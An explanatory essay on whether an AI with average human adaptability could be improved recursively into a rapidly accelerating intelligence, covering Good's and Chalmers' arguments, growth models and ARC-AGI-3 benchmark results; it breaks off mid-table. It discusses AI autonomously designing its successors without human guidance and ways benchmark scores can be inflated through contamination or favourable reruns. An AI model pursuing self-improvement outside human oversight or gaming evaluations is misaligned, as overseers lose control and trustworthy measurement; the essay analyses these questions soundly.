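# Whether an AI that adapts as well as an average person could be improved, step by step, into a much faster intelligence

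## What does the claim say?

The claim is that if an AI model learns new things as well as an average person, it can be improved over many rounds until intelligence advances far faster than people could advance it. In each round, the current version helps build a better one, which then helps more with the next. This process is called recursive self-improvement. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s, and the largest AI companies now discuss it as something they may bring about themselves. Most versions of the idea start with a machine that already outperforms people, so this one has a much lower starting point.

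That sentence packs together four assumptions:

1. A model reaches average human adaptability. Adaptability means how efficiently a system learns to do something new, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.
2. Adaptability at that level, together with the advantages a machine has over a person, is enough for useful AI research.
3. The resulting improvements raise the ability to make further improvements.
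4. Nothing outside the loop, such as a shortage of computing power, holds it back for long.

These assumptions can fail separately. A model could learn as well as an average person and still be unable to do useful AI research, since most people can't do it. AI could be good at the research, but if each discovery made the next one harder to find, progress would speed up for a while and then stop accelerating. Or the loop could work well but run slowly because most of the time was spent waiting for chips. The claim also treats learning as well as an average person as sufficient, but leaves open whether it is necessary. A system that learns slowly but has absorbed most of the published literature might be a good researcher, and AI research would then accelerate even though the first assumption was false.

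### How a model is made and improved

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and coding agents, is a network of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values. In the first stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce each error. Developers then train the model on worked examples, on people's judgements of its answers, and through reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the algorithm makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Training takes compute, the computing power that companies also use to run models and test research ideas.

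A model on its own only turns input into output. The software around it, called the harness, gives it memory, tools and a way to act. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat the model and harness as two parts of one agent because developers can improve either. More training changes the model's parameters, while better tools can make the agent more capable without changing them.

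*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives rough estimates of three trends in AI over the past decade. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and software efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute yields, about threefold. Their product is a little over eleven, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

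Software efficiency matters most for a fast loop because better algorithms come largely from research labour (thinking and coding), which an AI system can supply directly. Better chips require factories as well as research labour.

In rough outline, one round of improvement starts with an idea, perhaps a different mix of training data or a change to the way the network learns. Researchers try it on a small model and drop it if it fails. If it works, they combine it with other successful ideas and use a large amount of compute for a full training run. They then test the new model, repair its faults and build a harness for it. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). It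 describes most progress as unglamorous: "scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again".

The round becomes part of a loop when the new model takes over some of the engineering and research for its successor. At Anthropic, people wrote all the code until 2023. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and now agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. So some feedback already exists, but it is harder to determine how strong it is and how long one full round takes (the generation time).

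### Good's argument starts higher

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

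In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers fills in the argument's key step. In his reconstruction, a machine more intelligent than any human is also better than any human at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, then the machine it designs will be more intelligent than it is. The same reasoning applies to that second machine and to each machine after it.

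Good's premises don't imply that a machine at the average human level could design a better one. A fairly small number of specialists with years of training designed today's AI models, and a machine that only equals the average person at learning has no advantage over them.

Chalmers writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one far beyond that. Good's reasoning covers only the move from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers uses a separate premise for the move from AI to AI+. The claim that improvement can start from average human ability depends on that premise, or else on an improvement loop that can start without it. Later versions of the idea also tend to start above human level. The version discussed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence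 explosion* (2017) begins with a "seed AI" whose problem-solving ability slightly exceeds that of humans.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed building a machine with no more inborn intelligence than a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one that matched a baby. For a small percentage more, he expected to get "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. His guess for the date was 1978. This proposal is the closest precursor to the claim because it starts with the capacity to learn. But Good assumed that going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add little to the cost, and a machine of average adaptability would still need that improvement.

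Numbers or knowledge might make up the difference. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They think it plausible that such systems would eventually do a significant part of AI research even if they were no better at it than people, because there could be many of them and they could run fast. A system with average adaptability may also have more than average knowledge, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first system at the median human level to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Neither point shows that a thousand average learners could do the work of one good researcher, so the claim that such systems could do AI research needs separate evidence.

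### Four things "accelerated intelligence" can mean

The plainest meaning of "much faster intelligence" is the same thinking done in less time. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, which assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work and that the workers are machines running on those computers. The first doubling then takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and the fourth three months, so the total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that physical limits would stop it at some point.

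Thinking faster does not necessarily make a system more intelligent, though. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adapts an image from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge to argue that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Similarly, a mediocre researcher working a hundred times faster would run many more experiments, but they would still be mediocre. Speed and intelligence are not entirely separate, however. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out that extra computing produces better decisions when the algorithm uses it well.

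Intelligence can also grow if more copies of an AI run at once. A company can copy a trained model together with its memory, so it pays for the training only once, whereas every human researcher has to go through school. More efficient software also allows more copies, since the same chips can run twice as many if each needs half the compute. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that several recent models of an "intelligence explosion" in fact describe AI researchers becoming more numerous but not cleverer, and that "labour explosion" would be a more precise name.

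Better thinking means finding ideas that the earlier system would have missed no matter how fast it ran or how many copies of it were running. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who divides superintelligence the same way, into speed, collective and quality forms.

Speed, number of copies and quality describe a system at one moment, while the claim is about how quickly each system leads to a better one. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic far faster than any person but has never contributed to its own replacement. The three properties matter here only to the extent that they shorten the time to the next system or make it a bigger improvement.

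### With people in the loop, or without them

Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement only for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that AI has not reached that point. News coverage tends to follow this usage. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, an explainer for Axios, defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. But in the same article's example from OpenAI, AI systems run the experiments under human direction.

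Ord uses the term much more broadly, for anything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The broad sense fits the claim better, because a version that "helps to make the next" may work alongside many people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system rather than of one isolated agent. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) recommends that people stay involved as collaborators, on the grounds that this will be quicker and safer than leaving AI to improve itself.

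The distinction affects how fast each round can go. Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of the work in a round and does it instantly, while people do the remaining tenth at their old pace and the steps must be done in order. The round then takes a tenth of the time it used to. It cannot get shorter until AI takes over some of the remaining work or people find a quicker way to do it.

### Repeated improvement need not accelerate

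A process of improvement is recursive only if the system gets better at improving itself. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) does not count a system that merely acquires more memory, because it performs better but is no better at improving itself. It would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. Liu and colleagues call the part that must improve the "improver", meaning whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes. An agent can get steadily better at its tasks while its improver stays the same. For example, a model that gains ten points at translation may be no better at AI research.

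Progress may slow down even when the AI making the improvements gets better. Suppose a laboratory scores its models on their ability to do AI research. The current model scores 100, each round of improvement takes a year, and the first round adds 10 points. Progress after that depends on how each gain compares with the one before it.

| Size of each gain | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
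|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous gain | 110 | 115 | 119 | 120 |
| Always 10 points | 110 | 120 | 150 | 200 |
| Always 10% of the score | 110 | 121 | 161 | 259 |
| 10% at first, then 2 percentage points more each round | 110 | 123 | 192 | 563 |

Every row shows repeated improvement. If each gain is half the previous one, the score never passes 120. Gains of 10 points a year can continue indefinitely, but they shrink relative to the score, from 10% in the first year to about 5% in the tenth. A constant 10% gain is exponential growth, so the score becomes very large even though the percentage rate never changes. The growth rate itself rises only in the bottom row. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration if it happens without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They identify Good's word "unquestionably" as the mistake, because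 even full automation of AI research need not produce an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some part of the loop hits a bottleneck.

All four rows also show 110 after the first round, so a company that measures one speed-up cannot tell from that number alone which row applies to it.

A very small difference can determine whether growth levels off or accelerates. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each time the team drew the control rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Then one more pull brought the number of new neutrons per neutron to 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky uses the example to ask whether thinking spent on improving thinking yields more than was put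 in, not as evidence about AI. If it does not, he calls the result an "intelligence fizzle".

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which progress keeps accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability. Definitions vary widely. The one in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) requires exponential growth in capabilities, which the constant 10% would satisfy. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is steeper growth than anything in the table. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow such a curve to the end.

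The table also assumes that every round takes a year, but real rounds may vary in length. Even fixed 10-point gains would arrive faster and faster if rounds kept getting shorter. If each training run takes longer than the last, progress per year could slow even while the percentage gain per round rises.

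## Do AI systems adapt as well as an average person?

Most AI tests measure what a system can do, so they are poor evidence of whether it adapts as well as an average person. A model that passes a medical exam may have learned medicine quickly, or it may have trained on medical textbooks and thousands of old exam papers. To compare its adaptability with a person's, a test has to account for what each already knew and how much practice each had.

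### Two ways to define adaptability

The AI researcher François Chollet set out to do this in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper that defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. On his view, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) restate it in *ARC Prize 2025*, an artificial general intelligence is a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems for which nobody designed or trained it. A simplified form of his formula, for systems that reach the same level of skill, is:

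> intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond anything the system met while learning. Prior knowledge is the relevant information it started with, and experience is what it took in along the way. Suppose two systems master the same task, and the difficulty is 10 units. One started with 2 units of relevant knowledge and needed 3 of experience, so it scores 10 ÷ (2 + 3) = 2. The other started with 40 and needed 10 more, so it scores 10 ÷ (40 + 10) = 0.2. An exam would rate them equally because both mastered the task. The full formula defines these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job. Nobody can calculate that length in general, so in practice the formula is a guide to designing tests.

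In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) agree that learning matters more than a list of skills, but they reject generality as the goal. Their "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" is a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They argue that human intelligence only looks general because people don't notice what they can't learn. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is very good by human standards but poor compared with an ordinary chess program.

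They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the theorem covers every possible problem, including ones with no pattern to find. It doesn't rule out one system that handles all the problems people care about. They also quote a related objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They answer that real brains never have enough of any of these.

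The same system can score differently under the two definitions. A model trained on most of the world's public code will pick up a new programming language in minutes, which makes it highly adaptable by the speed measure. Under Chollet's formula it would score lower because it had already seen so much code. The first assumption uses Chollet's definition. It also compares AI with people, which Goldfeder and colleagues think is a mistake. They have a point about self-improvement, because a system that quickly learned to do AI research but could never learn to drive would fail the comparison with an average person, even though being unable to drive would not slow its self-improvement.

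### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds tests based on his definition. The first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are sets of puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third test is a set of 135 video games, and the foundation describes how it made them in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

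A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Each game's controls are some combination of five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying things and then plan how to reach the goal. The games use no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and require only what small children know about objects, shapes, simple physics and other agents. The first level is easy and teaches the basic controls. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

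The designers tried to block shortcuts. They rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries. To check that two games were different, they looked for a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for an annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

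The score depends on action efficiency, meaning how few actions a system needs compared with people who are also meeting the game for the first time. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for each completed level as:

> level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

Because of the square, a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level it doesn't finish scores zero. The game's score is an average of its level scores in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. Here is an invented game with five levels:

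| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.06 and the weights add up to 15, so the game's score is about 47%. It could not have exceeded 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, however well the AI had played the first four levels. The total score is the unweighted average of the scores for all the games.

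A system that beats the baseline can earn a small bonus. ARC Prize caps the level score at 1.15, but the formula in the technical report caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of about 1.32. In both versions, the number of levels completed still limits a game's score.

A system can score low even if it finishes every level of every game. If it took three and a half times as many actions as the baseline, it would score about 8%.

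### The baseline is better than average

Whether a score of 100% means "as adaptable as an average person" depends on who set the human baseline. The foundation recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid each about $130, plus $5 for every game they finished, and allowed one attempt per game. At launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of about ten players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation soon switched to the median player because one lucky early choice could set a standard that no amount of reasoning would match.

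But the baseline is the median among the people who *completed the level*. If ten people try a level and five complete it, the third-fastest of those five sets the baseline, and the five who got stuck don't affect it.

In the public games, which are the easier ones, testers finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one of the games finished it, but only two of the twelve who played another, sp80, did. The median player of sp80 completed two of its six levels, which limits that person's score for the game to 14%. ARC Prize lists the levels that testers completed in each public game. Even if every completed level had earned full marks, the average tester's score would be about 64% at most. The true figure must be lower, since some players were slower than the baseline on levels they completed.

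So an average person would score far below 100% on this test. The foundation is right that people can solve all of the games, in the sense that at least two people finished each one.

Some players who failed might have succeeded if they had kept trying. Failed attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20, and because each win paid $5, they could earn more by leaving a hard game for an easier one. The players were also paid volunteers in San Francisco, not a random sample of humanity. Despite these limitations, a score of 100% means matching a fairly successful player.

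### From half a percent to 100%

The first scores were very low. The Decoder reports that the best model at launch scored 0.37% under the original baseline. Under the revised baseline, the best launch score was about 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

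Then scores rose very quickly. The table shows results on the semi-private games for two setups that differ in how much the model keeps from one move to the next. The dates and most of the scores come from ARC Prize. The standard-harness scores for October and November come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the 4 December competition results.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
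|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | none listed |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | none listed |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | none listed |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The best standard-harness score that Faisal reports is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. More thinking per move also made it cheaper to run on the standard harness, because it finished games in far fewer moves. It scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098.

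These systems still learn at a high cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers got through about nine games in a session, so they cost less than $20 a game. Action efficiency does not measure this difference in cost.

Smaller systems have improved too. For its yearly competition, the foundation makes entrants run their systems offline on limited hardware. The winner of a 30-day preview contest in mid-2025 scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture. The system mostly searched until something worked. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an openly available model on a single graphics card. Frieder's agents test guesses about a game's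 rules in short bursts of moves and write down what they have confirmed and ruled out.

### Does the harness count?

GPT-6 Astra's score rose 37 points, from 62.7% to 99.9%, with a change of harness. This caused a public argument because OpenAI used the higher figure to announce that the age of artificial general intelligence had begun. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a jump of about 55 points.

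The argument had started in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Models like GPT-5.6 write out private reasoning before they act, but the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. The model could see its past actions and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

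OpenAI changed both settings, so that the model kept its reasoning from move to move and old material was summarised, a process called compaction, where the official harness would have deleted it. The Chinese news report *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (凤凰网, 2026) states that the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote only a sixth as much text. The starting figure is above 7.8% because these were the easier public games. The Decoder quotes the foundation's reply that it uses one standard approach, without company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. By September the foundation was running models both ways. Its "provider adapter" does what OpenAI's two settings do, while the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.

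Other developers added much more than memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents Schema, a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program. The model checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, corrects the program, and uses it to plan moves before making them in the game. With Claude models, Schema scored 98.98%. NVIDIA (2026) connected AVO, an agent it had built to speed up code on its chips, to the same games. AVO adds long-term memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. With Claude Opus 5, it completed all 183 public levels and scored 100%.

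Both results look better than they are. NVIDIA compares its 100% with a 30% baseline for Claude Opus 5, but that 30% comes from the harder private games, so the harness doesn't account for the whole difference. If Schema's first score on a game is below 80, it runs the game again with a stronger model and keeps the better score, whereas the human testers got one attempt. The foundation never reports public-game scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

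The case against counting a harness is that the people who built it may have put their own understanding of the games into it. The technical report describes a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left the score at 0% on another, so it did not give the model a general ability to learn. The foundation holds that a truly general system would not need people to prepare it for each new kind of task.

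This objection is weak against the provider adapter, which contains nothing about the games. The adapter preserves the model's own thoughts between moves, and the human testers could remember theirs too. It also worked on private games that its makers had not seen. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Longer private reasoning therefore can't explain most of the gain, and an intact record of the game seems a likelier cause.

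A sensible rule is to count a harness as part of a system's adaptability if it helps on tasks its builders didn't have in mind. By that rule the adapter counts and the Duke harness doesn't. Schema and AVO fall in between, since their general methods might carry over to other tasks but their scores come from games that anyone could study. For recursive self-improvement the whole system matters anyway, because any system that does AI research will have a harness too.

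The best AI systems have probably passed the average tester with either harness, so the choice of harness matters less to this comparison than the argument about it suggests. Testers averaged at most 64% on the easier games, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the harder ones with the standard harness.

### How much practice did the models have?

More experience lowers a system's score in Chollet's formula, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how much experience these models had. Once a test is public, a company can have a model invent thousands of similar tasks, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful attempts. After enough of this training, the test's tasks are no longer very new to the model.

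The foundation thinks this happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose. While testing Google's Gemini 3, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning the test's name or explaining which number stood for which colour. The model still used the test's colour code in its reasoning. There is no comparable evidence for the games, but the foundation can only use the models through the companies' interfaces, so it cannot check.

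Scores on other tests give some reason for suspicion. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on the Intelligence Index, which the independent firm Artificial Analysis calculates from many tests. The new model improved at long pieces of knowledge work and made up fewer facts, but got worse at scientific programming and at reasoning over long texts. A large rise in general learning ability ought to raise scores more widely. However, the index mostly measures what a model already knows how to do, so a model could become a better learner without scoring much higher.

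People bring experience too. An adult tester has spent decades handling objects and may have played hundreds of video games. Chollet's formula would subtract that experience as well, but the foundation's scoring doesn't adjust for what either people or AI systems already knew. The private games limit how much practice can help, because a system trained on similar games must still discover the rules of each new one. The 99.9% result therefore shows that the model learned new games on first contact, but not how much practice at this kind of learning it needed beforehand.

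### What the games leave out

A typical human attempt at one of the games lasted seven or eight minutes, which is too short to test how well someone learns a job. Learning a job takes months, and there are no levels or final screen to confirm a win. A new employee has to find out which colleagues to trust and which rules people actually follow, and may not discover for half a year that an early decision was wrong.

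The games also don't require a system to keep what it has learned. A model can learn from its context, the temporary text it is working with, or through training, which changes its parameters. Frieder's agents learn during a game only through their context and their own files, with no training on the games themselves, and the provider adapter also works by preserving context. The model's parameters are therefore the same after a game as before it. Someone who plays nine of these games in an afternoon will probably be slightly better by the ninth, even without taking notes.

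Researchers call the lasting kind of learning continual learning. Saved files can replace some of it, because an agent can read last week's notes before starting work. But notes hold only what somebody thought to write down, and much of a skilled worker's ability is hard to put into words. The agent must also find and reread the right notes each time. Another method, test-time training, does change the parameters, by training a system briefly on the new task before it answers. Chollet and colleagues credit this method for the winning entries in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. But those systems adapt to one puzzle at a time, and the scoring gives no credit for carrying anything over to the next. None of these results shows an AI system getting steadily better at a job by doing it.

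This gap may matter less for recursive self-improvement than for ordinary work, because a company can train the next model on records of what the last one did. Learning then happens from one model to the next, so the time between models matters more.

The evidence on sample efficiency, or how much a system can learn from a few examples, is better but mixed. The early ARC puzzles test this directly, since a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle gives three worked examples. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the harder set, ARC-AGI-2. But the model had already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the score doesn't show how little information it needs in total.

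A few researchers have tried to remove that head start. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle in front of it, for about 20 minutes. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, with seven million parameters, reaches 45% on that test but only 8% on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2026, a network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard, according to Faisal. The best entry of any kind in the previous year's competition scored 24%. Systems can therefore learn without a huge store of prior knowledge, and they are getting better at it. The gap between 36% and the large models' 96% suggests that those models still gain a lot from what they already know, although differences in size and computing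 power must account for some of it.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI reasoning was reliable only where a model's training data covered the subject and something could check the answers, and that human reasoning had no such limit. The later game scores don't really refute this. Each game has new rules, but its elements are familiar, such as objects that move, collide or block the way. Reaching the next level also confirms that a guess was right, which is much more confirmation than many jobs offer.

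The games do not test physical skill, and their designers made them turn-based so that reflexes would not matter. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that movement is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. An AI that learns games faster than most people may be unable to learn to lay bricks. That rules out a broad claim of human-level adaptability, but it is a minor obstacle to the loop because AI research happens mostly at a computer.

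### The first assumption holds in a narrow form

By late 2026, the best AI systems could learn short, unfamiliar, computer-based tasks with clear feedback at least as efficiently as an average person, measured by the number of actions they took. With a harness that preserved their reasoning, they matched or beat the median successful player, which is a higher standard than the first assumption requires.

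The assumption that AI systems adapt as well as an average person isn't established for learning in general. No result here covers months of work, skills that accumulate on the job, or subjects where there is little training data and nobody can check the answer quickly. If the formula counts everything a model absorbed in training, the comparison could easily favor people.

The foundation takes a similar view of its own test. In its technical report, written before any model had come close to closing the gap between AI and people, it called that gap a moving target. TNW reports that after the September results, the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas.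 That is a different skill from learning the rules of a game someone else made, and AI research needs both.

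## Is average human adaptability enough to do AI research?

Average people don't do AI research, which is an obvious problem for the second assumption. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, puts the share of people who become scientists or engineers of any kind at roughly 1%, and very few of those work on AI. People also haven't used their adaptability to make themselves much more intelligent, although there are billions of them. *AI self-improvement is possible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out this objection and credits it to the economist Robin Hanson. If neither people nor institutions have become ultra-intelligent by improving themselves, perhaps self-improvement soon reaches diminishing returns.

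Both facts are weaker evidence than they look. Most people never study AI, so their absence from the field doesn't show that they couldn't contribute after years of training. People have also improved their thinking collectively, through writing, universities and computers, and Hall notes that science and technology have long grown exponentially. The brain has stayed almost the same because nobody has had a good way to redesign it.

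### What a machine can do that a person can't

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists fourteen advantages that AI systems might have over human programmers, several of which bear on Hanson's objection. Besides copying a model and running it faster, developers can edit it, test the result and undo any harmful change, whereas a change to human genes would take about twenty years to show its effect on an adult mind. Developers may also be able to merge what several copies have learned into one model.

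These differences make human history a poor guide to what machines with human-level ability would do. But copying an AI or running it faster only multiplies the ability it already has. Editing it can raise the ability itself, but someone first has to do the AI research to find edits that help.

*AI self-improvement is possible* answers Hanson differently, arguing that every child already improves itself. Humans take longer to grow up than any other animal, which is a large evolutionary disadvantage, so a long childhood must do something useful. Children also learn to walk more slowly than other animals do, although their adult reaction times are similar. The essay concludes that a child's brain builds simple systems which then help to build better ones, and that self-improvement can therefore start below the adult human level. One commenter objected that human development is slow because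 a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, so much of the brain's growth must wait until after birth. Even if the essay is right that self-improvement can start from a low level, children have adults to teach them, and their improvement stops at ordinary adult ability.

### From average to better than anyone

Chalmers needs an argument for the step from AI at the average human level to AI beyond the most intelligent human, because Good's reasoning only begins there. His argument depends on how people would make the first human-level AI:

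1. They will use an "extendible" method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. Soon afterwards, they will be able to extend it.
3. The extended method will produce AI that is more intelligent than any human.

Chalmers defines "extendible" so that the second and third steps follow, so the argument depends mainly on the first. Some methods would not be extendible. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the method to get geniuses. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron might also create it, but a more accurate simulation would be no smarter. Chalmers thinks machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. He wrote this in 2010, before anyone knew which method would get furthest, and today's models come from machine learning. Their scores on ARC-AGI-3 passed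 the average tester's within months and kept rising, so average human ability does not seem to be a natural stopping point.

The argument is still incomplete, because people might be able to improve a method a little without it taking them past the most intelligent human. Chalmers considers it implausible, but not impossible, that human intelligence lies at a peak with no easy path upwards.

More importantly for the second assumption, the people who built the first system could extend the method themselves. In that case, a machine of average adaptability wouldn't have to do any AI research. Human researchers would improve it until it was good enough to help, and recursive self-improvement would start later, with a better machine. Average adaptability would be enough only in the sense that a company able to build one such machine could probably build a better one.

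To argue that machines could take over the work, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it by comparing Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, with an average human. He considers the gap in their design ability relatively small, yet Turing's designs led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing of importance. The example supports his view that gains in ability would not taper off, but it weakens the claim that the process can start from a machine of average human ability, because it implies that the average designer contributes almost nothing.

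### Thirteen days of study

A machine might make up for average talent by studying for much longer. Suppose that becoming a competent AI researcher takes 16,000 hours of study and practice, or eight years at 40 hours a week. An AI system learns exactly as well per hour as a person does, but it runs 50 times as fast and never stops. Each day it gets through 50 × 24 = 1,200 hours of study, so it finishes in:

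> 16,000 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 13 days

Once the machine is trained, its developers can copy it. Training a thousand people to the same level would take 16 million hours of study, while a thousand copies of the machine need no study beyond what the first one did.

The factor of 50 is only an illustration. Hall imagined a factor of 1,000, assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper for ten years after the first human-level AI. Such a machine could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

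The calculation's main assumption is that more time makes up for average talent. The table shows how the result changes with this assumption and one other.

| Assumption | Time needed |
|---|---|
| The average learner needs 16,000 hours | 13 days |
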